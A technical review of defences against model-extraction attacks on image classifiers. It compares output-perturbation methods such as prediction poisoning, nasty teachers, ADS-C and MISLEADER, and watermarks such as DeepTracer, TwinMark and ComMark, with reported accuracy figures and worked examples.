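Here s is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The constant β sets the size of the change, γ sets its shape, and c rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

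The source model in the worked example returned (0.946, 0.047, 0.006). With β and γ both at 0.5, the service would return (0.651, 0.169, 0.180) instead. Class 1 still has the highest probability, but class 3 now ranks above class 2, so the copy would learn the wrong order for those two. The function both rises and falls, so two different original probabilities can produce the same altered one, which makes the alteration hard to undo.

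On CIFAR-10, with 19,200 queries, the defence cut the copy's agreement with the source model from 82% to 40%. The service's own accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, but the defence changed its top choice on 15% of inputs. On the other five datasets, the defence changed the top choice on at most 1% of inputs.

Lee and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the defence. Training with a squared error gave 18% agreement. Learning to reverse the function, using 16,670 pairs of original and altered outputs, gave 22%. Training on top choices alone gave 78%, so the defence reduced agreement by 4 points instead of 42 against the best of these attackers.

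They present this as a success because they aimed to force the attacker to discard the probabilities and send more queries. With unaltered probabilities, an attacker needed only 4,800 queries to reach 78% on CIFAR-10, a quarter as many. On MNIST, the defence multiplied the number of queries needed by about 64. At the prices they quote, $1 to $10 per thousand queries, the extra 14,400 queries on CIFAR-10 would have cost between $14 and $144. The defence would therefore hinder an attacker short of suitable images more than one short of money.

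### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who had earlier developed the Knockoff Nets attack, proposed a defence called prediction poisoning, which chooses the altered probabilities to misdirect the copy's training. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the copy's logits is q − p. Multiplying this by a matrix J, which describes how each weight affects the logits, gives the gradient for the weights. The defence looks for altered probabilities p̂ that make J(q − p̂) point as far away as possible from J(q − p). The defender can't see the copy's weights, so J has to come from a stand-in model.

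A later method, gradient redirection, lets the defender choose the direction in which to push the copy. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) introduced it and reports that it disturbs the copy's gradients more than the previous best method did.

Prediction poisoning can lower the accuracy of the model it protects. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which proposes a label-only attack, reports that a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy stayed at 91.56% at one setting of the defence and fell to 89.45% at a stronger one.

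Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, tested both defences against two attacks that generate their own query images. One attack trains on probabilities and the other on top choices. The defences could change the probabilities by up to 1 in total, counting increases and decreases, which is enough to move half of the probability to other classes. These are the accuracies of copies with a ResNet-18 design:

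| Attack | No defence | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | 87.4% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, top choices | 84.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilities | 58.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, top choices | 72.6% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

Neither defence lowered the label-only attack's score by as much as a point. On CIFAR-100, that attack also made the better copy with no defence in place, using 10 million queries where the attack on probabilities used 200 million. However, its image generator had an advantage because it had already trained on real images from unrelated classes. A defender who tested only the attack on probabilities would report a 20-point drop and miss an attack that makes a better copy with fewer queries.

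### Nasty teachers

A defender can also retrain the source model so that its ordinary outputs are misleading. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call such a model a nasty teacher. They start with a normally trained model and train a second one of the same design to minimise:

CE(y, n) − ω · T² · KL(n_T ‖ p_T)

Here n is the new model's output and p is the normal model's. The cross-entropy keeps the new model accurate. Because of the minus sign, training also pushes the new model's softened probabilities away from the normal model's. The small weight ω, between 0.004 and 0.01, keeps this from ruining the new model's accuracy. The new model typically gives high probabilities to several classes at once, so for a picture of a bird it might also give "dog" a high probability.

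The attacker in their main tests had the source model's whole training set with true labels, and used the mixed loss with α = 0.9. The temperature was 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the other datasets. These are the copies' accuracies when the source model was a ResNet-18:

| Dataset and copy | True labels only | Normal source model | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
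| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | 86.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 55.7% | 58.1% | 23.2% |

The nasty teachers lost at most 1 point of accuracy in these tests. The defence damaged the copies much more, especially MobileNetV2, but an attacker training that model could have reached 69.1% accuracy by setting α to 0. The defence could therefore take away at most the 4 points that distillation from the normal model had added.

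Ma and colleagues varied α and found that copies of the nasty teacher did better when α was small. They argue that lowering α doesn't defeat the defence, because the attacker then learns less from the source model. That is right for an attacker who has true labels, but it supports only the claim that the defence removes the benefit of distillation, which was between 0.3 and 4 points in these examples. This is a narrower claim than "undistillable". An attacker who has images but no labels could use the nasty teacher's top choices as training labels. These would be good labels for CIFAR-10, where the nasty teacher classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but the experiments don't include a copy trained on them.

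Higher temperatures generally made the nasty teacher more damaging, so a tester who reused the temperature that worked best on the undefended model could overestimate this defence.

### Replies and a successor

Two groups soon showed that changing only how the copy is trained lets it learn much more from a nasty teacher than the teacher's designers had found.

*Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, by Kundu, Sun and colleagues, reports its larger gains for copies that the defence had left with very low accuracy. The accuracy of a MobileNetV2 copy of a CIFAR-100 model rose from 7.1% to 66.6%. Training on the true labels alone gave 69.2%, so even the improved copy was less accurate than a model trained without the source model. In six of twelve combinations of dataset, source model and copy, the copy was more accurate than the model trained on labels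 alone, by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of that advantage may not come from the source model, because in their method the copy also learns from its own outputs.

Kundu and colleagues also found that a nasty teacher reduces the accuracy of models distilled from its copies. A ResNet-18 copy of a nasty teacher had 72.5% accuracy, and a second ResNet-18 distilled from that copy had 71.0%, compared with 77.6% for a ResNet-18 trained on labels.

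Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) report in *Distilling the Undistillable* that they improved what copies learn from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. A gain that large probably also started from a copy that had barely trained. They count an attack as theft only if the copy is more accurate than the same network trained without the source model. They count a method as a defence if it makes the copy worse than it would otherwise have been, so a method can qualify even when theft still succeeds.

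Yilmaz and Keles (2024), in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, built a stronger version of the nasty teacher. They create an adversarial example from each training image, take the model's output for it and keep only the few highest logits. Then they train the model to give similar outputs for the original image while still predicting the correct class. This training aims to produce consistent false peaks, whereas a nasty teacher's outputs only have to differ from a normal model's.

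On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 source model, a ShuffleNetV2 copy had 74.4% accuracy without a defence, 65.0% with a nasty teacher and 43.3% with the new method. The source model's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.6%. An attacker who had the true labels could train on them alone and get 72.1%, so the new method reduced that attacker's accuracy by only 2.3 points.

Yilmaz and Keles also tested a simpler method that leaves the source model unchanged and sets the probabilities of all but the top few classes to zero. The same copy then had 50.5% accuracy. This copy was trained to match the zeros too, and an attacker who matched only the nonzero probabilities might do much better.

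### ADS-C: a penalty from two proxy models

ADS-C, which Ullah and Khojasteh published in July 2026, alters the probabilities in each answer as the service returns it and guarantees that the top choice never changes. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a defence for text generated by language models, and does not require retraining the source model.

The defender trains a small proxy model to stand in for the attacker's copy. Let ℓ be the average KL divergence from the source model's outputs to the proxy's on a set of held-out images, and let g be the gradient of ℓ with respect to the proxy's weights. Moving the weights along g makes the proxy imitate the source model less closely.

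Suppose the proxy takes one training step on an input, with class k as the target. The step moves the weights in the direction that raises ln r(k), where r(k) is the proxy's probability for that class. To a first approximation, ℓ changes in proportion to the product of g and the gradient of ln r(k). If the product is positive, training on class k makes the proxy worse, so the defender wants to give that class more probability.

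The same product is also the rate at which ln r(k) changes when the weights move along g. The defender can therefore estimate it without computing a gradient for each query. The method keeps two fixed versions of the proxy, one with its weights moved a small distance ε along g and one moved the same distance the other way. The penalty for class k compares their probabilities, r₊ and r₋:

Δ_k = (ln r₊(k) − ln r₋(k)) / (2ε)

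The service then returns softmax(ln p + λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the defence. The defence adds two passes through small networks to each query.

### Why the unmodified penalty hurts the defender more

As λ rises, the penalty can push another class past the top one. The top class t starts with a lead of z_t − z_k over class k. Each unit of λ reduces that lead by c_k = Δ_k − Δ_t. The top choice changes when λ passes the flip threshold:

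λ* = the smallest value of (z_t − z_k)/c_k among classes with c_k > 0

On CIFAR-100, the class that gained fastest on the top class typically gained 17.4 per unit of λ, while the top class's median lead over the runner-up was 5.5. The penalty was also almost unrelated to this lead, with a rank correlation of 0.12, so inputs with small leads flipped first. At λ = 0.5, the service returned a different top class for 26.1% of CIFAR-100 inputs and 14.8% of CIFAR-10 inputs.

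These flips in the top choice lowered the source model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 12.2 points, while the copy lost only 5.9. A flip between two almost tied classes turns a right answer into a wrong one for an honest user, but it barely changes the probabilities the copy trains on. Ullah and Khojasteh calculate that flips accounted for 3.1 of the points the copy lost, and other changes, which left the top choice alone, for the remaining 2.8.

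Weaker settings avoided the flips but had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, neither model's accuracy changed by more than a point or two when λ was below about 0.12. The source model gives the lower-ranked classes so little probability that multiplying it several times still leaves very little.

Softening the returned probabilities before applying the penalty would leave more probability on the other classes for the penalty to change. But it also divides the top class's lead by the temperature T, which reduces the λ needed to change the predicted class by the same factor. At T = 4, a λ of 0.2 lowered the CIFAR-100 source model's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

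Before any attack, a defender can predict how much accuracy the source model will lose under the defence. The loss should equal the share of correctly classified inputs whose flip threshold lies below λ. At λ = 1 on CIFAR-100, the predicted loss was 34.9 points and the measured loss was 33.3.

### A budget for each input

ADS-C replaces the single strength λ with a separate one for each input:

λ(x) = the smallest value of (z_t − z_k − m)/c_k among classes with c_k > 0, limited to the range from 0 to λ

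The constant m is a small safety margin on the top class's lead, set to 0.05 in the experiments. If no other class gets closer to the top one, the defence applies the full λ to that input.

The proof that the top choice never changes is short. Softmax preserves differences between log-scores, so after the penalty the top class leads class k by (z_t − z_k) − λ(x) · c_k. There are three cases:

- If c_k is zero or negative, the lead stays the same or grows.
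- If c_k is positive and λ(x) is above zero, λ(x) is at most (z_t − z_k − m)/c_k, so a lead of at least m remains.
- If λ(x) is zero, nothing changes.

The lead is therefore always positive, provided that the source model has a single top class. This holds for any input, including unusual queries.

For example, suppose the source model has logits (5, 2, 0) and the penalties are (−0.5, 1.5, 5.5). As λ increases, class 2 gains on class 1 at a rate of 2 and would overtake it at λ = 3/2 = 1.5. Class 3 gains on class 1 at a rate of 6 and would overtake it at λ = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The flip threshold is the smaller value, 0.83, so the unmodified defence at λ = 1 would make class 3 the top choice. With m = 0.05, the budget is (5 − 0.05)/6 = 0.825.

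| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Logits plus 0.825 times the penalty | 4.59 | 3.24 | 4.54 |
| Original probabilities | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Unmodified defence, λ = 1 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| ADS-C, λ = 1 | 0.452 | 0.117 | 0.430 |

The user still gets class 1, by a margin of 0.05 in log-score. A copy trained on these probabilities learns that class 3 is almost as likely as class 1, although the source model gave class 3 a probability of less than 1%.

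### What the copies lost

With λ = 3, the strongest setting in the main tests, the copies did much worse at no cost to the source model's accuracy:

| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, with or without ADS-C | 71.2% | 92.7% | 80.1% |
| Copy, no defence | 47.3% | 81.4% | 47.8% |
| Copy, ADS-C | 30.0% | 51.8% | 34.5% |
| Loss, in points | 17.4 | 29.6 | 13.3 |
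| Label-only copy | 47.0% | 81.6% | not reported |

The source model would have lost 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points if the unmodified penalty had done the same damage. ADS-C also lowered the copy's fidelity, from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100 and from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10.

In the bottom row, the label-only copies were about as good as the undefended ones. Ullah and Khojasteh say that they designed the defence to remove the advantage of soft outputs, but at a temperature of 1 there was almost none to remove. An attacker who softened the undefended CIFAR-100 outputs could have gained about 5 points, so ADS-C might prevent a gain of about that size.

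Even that figure assumes that the attacker can't combine the top choices with the altered probabilities. The tests don't cover that combination, even though ADS-C guarantees that the returned top choice is the source model's own. The half-trained copy from the worked example, with logits (3, 2, 1), shows how much adding the label term could matter. At a temperature of 1, the gradients are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
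|---|---|---|---|
| KL term, original probabilities | −0.281 | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| KL term, ADS-C | 0.213 | 0.127 | −0.340 |
| Both terms, ADS-C, α = 0.5 | −0.061 | 0.186 | −0.125 |

With the KL term alone, ADS-C makes training lower the logit of the correct top choice. Adding the label term makes training raise it again. The blended target is (0.726, 0.059, 0.215), which puts class 1 well ahead but still ranks class 3 too high.

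This calculation for one input can't show how good a mixed copy would be. If the altered probabilities do more harm than good at every α, the attacker will drop them and keep the label-only copy. If they still contain useful information about some classes, the mixed copy could be better than the label-only one. The experiments also leave out attackers who soften the altered probabilities. The proxy always had the same design as the copy, which a real defender couldn't count on.

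### Attackers who know the guarantee

An attacker who knows how ADS-C works can trust every top choice, and knows that the defence leaves the probabilities unaltered when the source model's lead is no larger than m. This was the case for 0.4% of inputs at λ = 3 on CIFAR-100. Sending the same input repeatedly reveals nothing more, because the defence always returns the same answer for it.

Ullah and Khojasteh tested two ways to make the attacker less certain, one of which applies at least a small penalty to every input. A minimum strength of 0.05 altered every answer and lowered the source model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.3 points, but it did not make the copies any worse.

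The other ignores the budget on a random share of inputs, so some top choices become wrong. With a share of 10% on CIFAR-100, the source model lost 6.4 points of accuracy, the copy trained on probabilities fell from 30.0% to 25.9%, and the label-only copy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. So a defender can hurt the label-only attacker, but only by giving honest users wrong answers too. The label-only copy lost about 1.35 points for each point the source model lost. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.07, and when the defence ignored the budget on half of the inputs, it was slightly below 1 on both datasets.

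In all of these tests, the attacker uses either the probabilities or the top choices. Here too, no test uses the mixed loss, although an attacker who knows that the top choices are reliable has the most reason to use it. Ullah and Khojasteh leave open whether an attacker could estimate the penalty and subtract it.

### MISLEADER: no assumption about unusual queries

Some defences respond differently to queries that look unusual. Adaptive misinformation, for example, returns wrong answers mainly for inputs unlike the source model's training data. An attacker whose images resemble that data can avoid this.

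Cheng and colleagues therefore designed MISLEADER to treat every query alike. The defender replaces the source model with newly trained models and simulates an attacker during their training. The simulated attacker trains a copy on the new model's outputs for cropped, distorted and recoloured training images. The defender then trains the new model to keep its outputs close to the source model's on normal images while increasing their KL divergence from the copy's on the altered ones. Training alternates between the two models, so the new model keeps adapting as the copy learns to imitate it. The finished service averages the outputs of three such models, each with a different design.

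| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| Generated images, top choices | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Knockoff Nets | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 28.8% |

The service's own accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, probably because averaging several models tends to help.

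Unlike the other defences, MISLEADER also made the label-only attacker's copy much less accurate, by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100. It can do this because its new models don't have to keep the original's top choices. They can give different answers on generated images without losing accuracy for honest users, who never send such images. They have much less freedom on ordinary photographs, where their answers have to be right. A label-only attacker with real CIFAR-10 images would get labels from a service with 95.5% accuracy and should be able to train a good copy on them, though Cheng and colleagues don't report that test.

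Their attackers don't use the mixed loss either. The defender uses it to distil the new models from the original source model, combining a KL term, multiplied by T², with a label term.

### What honest users lose

A defence can leave accuracy unchanged and still make the probabilities useless. On CIFAR-100, Ullah and Khojasteh report an average KL divergence of 0.8 to 0.9 between the original and altered outputs at their recommended setting. The service therefore understates class probabilities by a factor of about 2.3 on average, with each class weighted by its original probability. Lee and colleagues measured divergences of 1.26 on CIFAR-10 and 3.27 on MNIST, or factors of about 3.5 and 26.

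In the example calculated by hand, ADS-C lowers the confidence in class 1 from 95% to 45%. A clinic with a 90% threshold would now send this scan to a doctor. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the problem, because ADS-C can change the confidence by different amounts for two scans that had the same original confidence.

Some users also rely on the probabilities of lower-ranked classes. Suppose class 3 is a serious disease, and the clinic orders a further test whenever its probability is above 2%. The source model gives it 0.6%, but ADS-C returns 43%, so the patient has an unnecessary test. Across many patients, the clinic could no longer use these probabilities to tell who needed the test.

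Most of the other papers don't measure this harm. Ma and colleagues, Yilmaz and Keles, and Cheng and colleagues judge the effect on users only by the source model's accuracy, although a nasty teacher's false peaks appear in every answer its customers receive.

A service could return only the top choice to customers who need nothing more. An attacker would then get no more information than a label-only attacker gets under ADS-C, and nobody would mistake altered numbers for real probabilities. A model is harder to protect when customers need calibrated probabilities, because an attacker with an ordinary account gets the same answers.

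## Watermarks: which ones pass into the copy

A watermark helps the owner of a stolen model only if the copy carries it too. Suppose an owner trains one model with a watermark and one without, and both return the same outputs for every query the attacker makes. The attacker would then get the same training data, and so the same copy, from either model. A copy can therefore inherit a watermark only if the watermark affects the outputs that the loss trains it to imitate, on the inputs that the attacker queries.

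Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the copy will inherit the mark. The signal may be too faint to learn, or the label term may pull the copy away from it.

### Marks in the weights and in secret triggers

Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, tested five earlier watermarks. Four hide a message in the model's weights, for example in their signs or last digits. The fifth trains the model to give secret, randomly chosen labels to 1,000 artificial images. The owner can later send these trigger images to a suspect model and count how many of its answers match the secret labels.

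The source models classified MNIST digits. The attacker had a fifth of the training images, which the owner had set aside, and trained a smaller network on both the true labels and the source model's softened outputs. At a temperature of 5, the copies had 98% accuracy, the same as the source models, and the scores for all five watermarks had fallen to zero. The scores are corrected for guessing, so zero means the copy did no better than chance. In more detailed results, the trigger mark scored 3.6%, but a copy of an unmarked model scored 1.8%.

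Watermarks in the weights don't pass into the copy because the copy starts from new weights in a network of a different size, and the outputs don't reveal the sign or last digit of any particular weight.

The trigger mark's failure is more surprising, because the mark survived every other change in the same tests. It still scored 100% after the researchers removed small weights from the source model, rounded the others, or trained the model further on new data. A mark can therefore withstand changes to its own model and still fail to pass into a copy.

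The triggers look nothing like digits, so the network has to memorise them separately. When Yang, Dang and Chang tracked a network's training on CIFAR-10, it learned the general patterns in the real images first and memorised the triggers later. They conclude that the two tasks use largely separate parts of the network. Memorising the triggers hardly changes the network's answers for ordinary images, and the attacker collects only those answers.

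### Tying the mark to ordinary predictions

Yang, Dang and Chang designed a watermark called ingrain to put some of the secret into the answers for ordinary images. The owner first trains a helper network on the triggers and their secret labels alone. The helper has the same design as the classifier, but its training includes no digits. The owner then trains the classifier on ordinary images to minimise:

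CE(y, p) + λ · ℓ(h, p_T)

Here y is the true label, p is the classifier's output, p_T is its softened output and h is the helper's output for the same image. ℓ measures how far apart p_T and h are, and λ sets the strength of the mark. The classifier also trains on the triggers directly, so the source model itself gives the secret label for every trigger.

The helper's outputs for digits are useless as classifications, but they come from connections that memorised the triggers. The second term mixes a little of these outputs into the classifier's probabilities, so a copy trained to match those probabilities also partly matches the helper. The copy therefore learns some of the secret labels even if the queries include no triggers. In a similar result from Hinton and colleagues, a network learned to recognise threes from soft outputs for other digits.

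At a temperature of 5, the marks compare as follows:

| Strength, λ | MNIST: source model's accuracy | MNIST: mark in the copy | CIFAR-10: source model's accuracy | CIFAR-10: mark in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 98% | 1.8% | 84% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 22.9% | 82% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 95% | 29.7% | 79% | 13.0% |
| 8 | 93% | 34.0% | 71% | 18.1% |

Even a score of 23% can be strong evidence. Without the correction for guessing, it means that the copy gave the secret label for about 306 of the 1,000 triggers. A model that wasn't copied from the owner's would match about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The owner only needs a count clearly above chance, so the mark can still be detected after most of it has disappeared.

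On CIFAR-10, watermarking lowers the source model's accuracy much more. With the weakest setting, almost none of the watermark passed into the copy. A setting that gave a watermark score of 13% lowered the source model's accuracy by 5 points, a loss few owners would accept in a product.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, pursued the same aim inside the network by adding a loss that makes it represent triggers and ordinary images in similar ways, so that it uses the same neurons for both. The DeepTracer watermark paper reports later tests on Fashion-MNIST, in which this method lowered the source model's accuracy by 5.2 points. The mark worked on 64% of triggers in a copy whose queries were slightly altered versions of original training images, but on none in a copy trained on public images. The second copy was also much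 less accurate, at 49% compared with 81%, so the choice of queries may not fully explain the difference.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested many watermarks against a common set of removal attacks in *How Robust Is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* They found that none was robust in practice. Designers had mostly tested their own watermarks against a few attacks, as designers of perturbation defences have also tended to do.

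### DeepTracer: triggers made from ordinary images

DeepTracer, published in 2025 by a different group (Yang and colleagues), builds its triggers from the same kind of data the source model uses. The owner shrinks four ordinary images, each from a different class, and joins them into one. A clustering method picks classes that are spread widely across the features the network uses. The secret label is the class an unmarked model is least likely to predict for such combinations.

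During training, an extra loss pulls the network's outputs for images with the same label together and pushes outputs for different labels apart. This moves the outputs for triggers closer to those for ordinary images of the secret class. The owner then makes a trial copy and keeps only triggers that work on both the source model and the trial copy but fail on an unmarked model. Of these, the owner selects the 2,000 on which the trial copy is most confident.

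Most of the effect comes from how the owner builds the triggers. In a CIFAR-10 test with public images as queries, 82% of the triggers worked in the copy even without the extra loss. Adding the loss raised this to 95%, and choosing the best triggers raised it to 99%.

In their KL-only distillation tests, Yang and colleagues varied the temperature. These are the lowest success rates on each dataset:

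| Dataset | Lowest share of triggers that worked in a copy |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.5% |

The threshold for an accusation is 20%, so the owner would have recognised every copy. Both the copy's accuracy and the mark's success tended to rise with temperature, then fell slightly above the best value. For this mark, an attacker who raises the temperature to get a better copy will usually copy more of the mark too.

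Ingrain's score, by contrast, fell when the temperature rose from 5 to 15. It dropped from 22.9% to 19.7% on MNIST at the weakest setting, and from 18.1% to 10.1% on CIFAR-10 at the strongest. The attacker in those tests also trained on true labels, so a loss without the factor of T² could explain the decline. An owner can't assume that different marks will respond to temperature in the same way.

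The attacker's choice of query images also affected how many triggers worked in the copy. When the attacker copied a CIFAR-10 model, 83% of the triggers worked if the queries were CIFAR-10 images, and more than 99% worked if they came from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet or NICO. Yang and colleagues suggest that images with varied content make it easier to learn a trigger that combines several classes. But the owner's trial copy had also been trained on Tiny-ImageNet, so the selection favoured triggers that pass into copies made with such images. An attacker who uses images from the source model's own field is a harder test of the watermark.

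Using a different network design for the copy also weakened the mark. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, the success rate was 83% when the copy had the source model's design and 42% when it was DenseNet161, a much deeper network. Both copies had about 83% accuracy.

Unmarked models scored 0% on the chosen triggers, but the owner had already thrown out every trigger that worked on an unmarked model. If the final check uses that same model, a score of zero is guaranteed. Only unmarked models that played no part in the selection can show how often the test would mistake an innocent developer's model for a copy.

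### High scores from useless copies

ComMark, a 2026 watermark by Yang and colleagues, uses triggers that look almost identical to ordinary images. The owner removes fine detail from an image, as JPEG compression does, and trains the model to give a secret label whenever that detail is missing. The mark therefore covers the whole image instead of one corner. Because the trigger is so similar to ordinary JPEG compression, an owner should check that customers' photographs don't set it off.

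In their distillation tests, the mark worked on at least 91% of triggers when copies trained on probabilities and at least 75% when they trained on top choices. But many of these copies were too poor for the result to mean much:

| Dataset | Source model's accuracy | Copy trained on probabilities: accuracy | Mark | Label-only copy: accuracy | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 94.1% | 25.3% | 99.0% | 30.1% | 98.5% |
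| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 62.7% | 94.5% | 45.7% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 22.9% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 75.9% |
| Faces | 51.8% | 12.8% | 96.2% | 1.1% | 80.2% |

With 100 classes, guessing gives 1% accuracy. A broken copy that answered every query with the secret label would have about that accuracy and would also score 100% on the watermark test. So a high watermark score is no evidence that a useless copy learned the trigger.

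The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing. The copy trained on probabilities got 62.7% of ordinary images right, so it could have given the secret label to at most 47% of them (the 10% that belong to that class plus the 37% it got wrong). It gave the secret label to 94.5% of the triggers, so it must respond to the trigger itself. A tester can measure the actual rate by counting how often each copy gives the secret label to ordinary images.

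### TwinMark: a separate mark for each kind of output

The condition for inheritance has two parts, and DeepTracer mostly tests the part about inputs. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) tests the part about outputs. Some services return class probabilities, and others return features, the internal numbers that a network computes before it predicts a class. The paper's watermark, TwinMark, writes the same 64-bit message into both.

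To mark the logits, the owner uses a secret key to turn the message into a different pattern of small numbers for each class. The service then adds the predicted class's pattern to the logits. Each pattern sums to zero across the classes, so the softmax doesn't cancel any part of it. On CIFAR-100, the pattern shifts a typical logit by about 0.1 and moves about 2.5% of the probability between classes.

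To check a suspect model, the owner sends it labelled test images, averages its logits for each class, and compares the averages with the secret patterns. The averaging is needed because the pattern is too small to recognise in one answer. The main tests used 10,000 images, 100 for each class. An unrelated model should get half of the 64 bits right, and the owner can accuse a model that gets at least 46 right.

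The attackers trained two kinds of copy. One kind used the mixed loss, with α = 0.59 on the KL term, a temperature of 4.538, and 0.41 on the cross-entropy with labels. The other kind learned to match the source model's features, and used the same cross-entropy to train its classifier. These are the average shares of wrong bits in ten copies of each kind:

| Copy trained on | Errors in the logit mark | Errors in the feature mark | Copies recognised |
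|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and labels | 11.1% | 49.8% | 10 of 10, by the logit mark |
| Features and labels | 49.5% | 3.4% | 10 of 10, by the feature mark |

The feature-matching copies are more informative. They also produced class scores, with 58% accuracy, but learned them from labels, and their logits did not show the source model's logit mark. The absence of the feature mark in copies trained on probabilities is weaker evidence, because the part of the network tested for that mark was never trained in those copies.

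All of these copies started from the same random weights as their source models. Karim and colleagues point out that distillation between such models can pass on traits that the imitated outputs don't express. A mark could therefore have appeared in a copy trained on outputs that didn't express it, but none did. Marks could also pass into copies that didn't share the source model's starting weights. When the attackers used four other network designs, the owner recognised 19 of 20 copies by the logit mark and all 20 by the feature mark.

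The watermark reduced the source model's accuracy from 62.6% to 61.3% and more than doubled its training time. When the logit pattern was added to an already trained model, the owner recognised only two of ten copies. In the full method, a penalty during training keeps the model's own logits from resembling the secret patterns, which probably makes the message easier to read.

Karim and colleagues also tested an older watermark, CosWM, which adds a wave-like signal to the returned probabilities. With the same data and network designs, its test detected the watermark in nine of ten source models and in none of their copies. So a watermark can be detectable in the source model's outputs and still not pass into the copy. But the two watermarks changed the outputs by different amounts, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs.

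#### Temperature and a mark in the logits

The attackers' temperature probably helped the logit mark. Take the source model from the worked example, with logits (5, 2, 0), and suppose that the owner adds the pattern (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). A copy whose logits match the unmarked ones would receive these pushes from the KL term:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | +0.012 | −0.012 | +0.0001 |
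| T = 4 | +0.045 | −0.058 | +0.013 |

At a temperature of T = 1, the pattern on the least likely class has almost no effect on training. With 100 classes, most of the pattern falls on unlikely classes, so copies trained at a low temperature could carry a much weaker mark. The TwinMark tests used temperatures between 3.7 and 4.5, so an owner should also test at T = 1.

#### Removal, false alarms and access

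The researchers then tried five existing removal methods on the finished copies. Four of them erased the logit mark from every copy trained on probabilities, and the fifth erased it from none. The methods lowered the copies' accuracy by 11 to 19 points. Copies of unmarked models lost about as much, so the damage comes from the methods themselves. A gentler method might remove the mark with less loss of accuracy, and Karim and colleagues do not claim otherwise. None of the five methods removed the feature mark, but none of them retrained the part of the network that the feature test examines.

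The test flagged none of the ten independently trained source models, but by the bound for ten clean models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%. In a larger check with 100 keys, only two caused false alarms, but one of those flagged 18 of 30 unmarked models. The stated error rate is an average over keys, so an owner should try the chosen key on unmarked models before relying on it.

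TwinMark also needs the copy to learn from full probabilities and the owner to read full probabilities or logits from the suspect. Karim and colleagues did not cover services that return only the top label or the top few classes. DeepTracer's test is easier to use in this respect because it needs only the suspect's top choice for each trigger.

### Copies trained on top choices

A watermark is less likely to pass into the copy if the attacker sees only the model's top label. TwinMark's small pattern will rarely change that label, so these copies should inherit little or none of it. A trigger mark is more likely to carry over, provided the attacker's queries include images similar enough to the triggers.

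Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tested triggers that weren't similar to the attacker's inputs. A hyperdimensional classifier turns each input into a long list of numbers, 10,000 in this study, and picks the class whose stored list is closest. The researchers marked such classifiers, and ordinary neural networks for comparison, with 50 artificial triggers that had random labels. The attacker sent ordinary inputs to the marked model and trained a new model of the same design on the class it picked for each input.

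The neural networks and two of the three hyperdimensional designs carried the watermark reliably, matching at least 47 of the 50 triggers on average. Copying these three kinds of model across four datasets and three seeds gave 36 copies, all of which failed the ownership test. The copies agreed with their source models on 87% to 99% of test inputs. On MNIST, the copied neural networks matched 5 of 50 triggers on average, the number expected by chance with ten classes. When the attacker instead continued training the stolen networks themselves, they still matched all 50 triggers, as in the 2019 results.

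Poursiami and colleagues attribute the loss to the triggers, which lie far from anything the attacker queried. The comparison in the DeepTracer paper supports this explanation. Its attackers copied a CIFAR-10 model with public images, and the same queries produced both kinds of copy:

| Triggers | Unmarked model | Copy trained on probabilities | Label-only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTracer, four classes combined | 0% | 98.8% | 74.7% |
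| An earlier mark, two classes combined | 2.0% | 92.2% | 36.2% |
| Abstract art | 9.7% | 43.8% | 25.2% |
| Ordinary images with added text | 6.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% |

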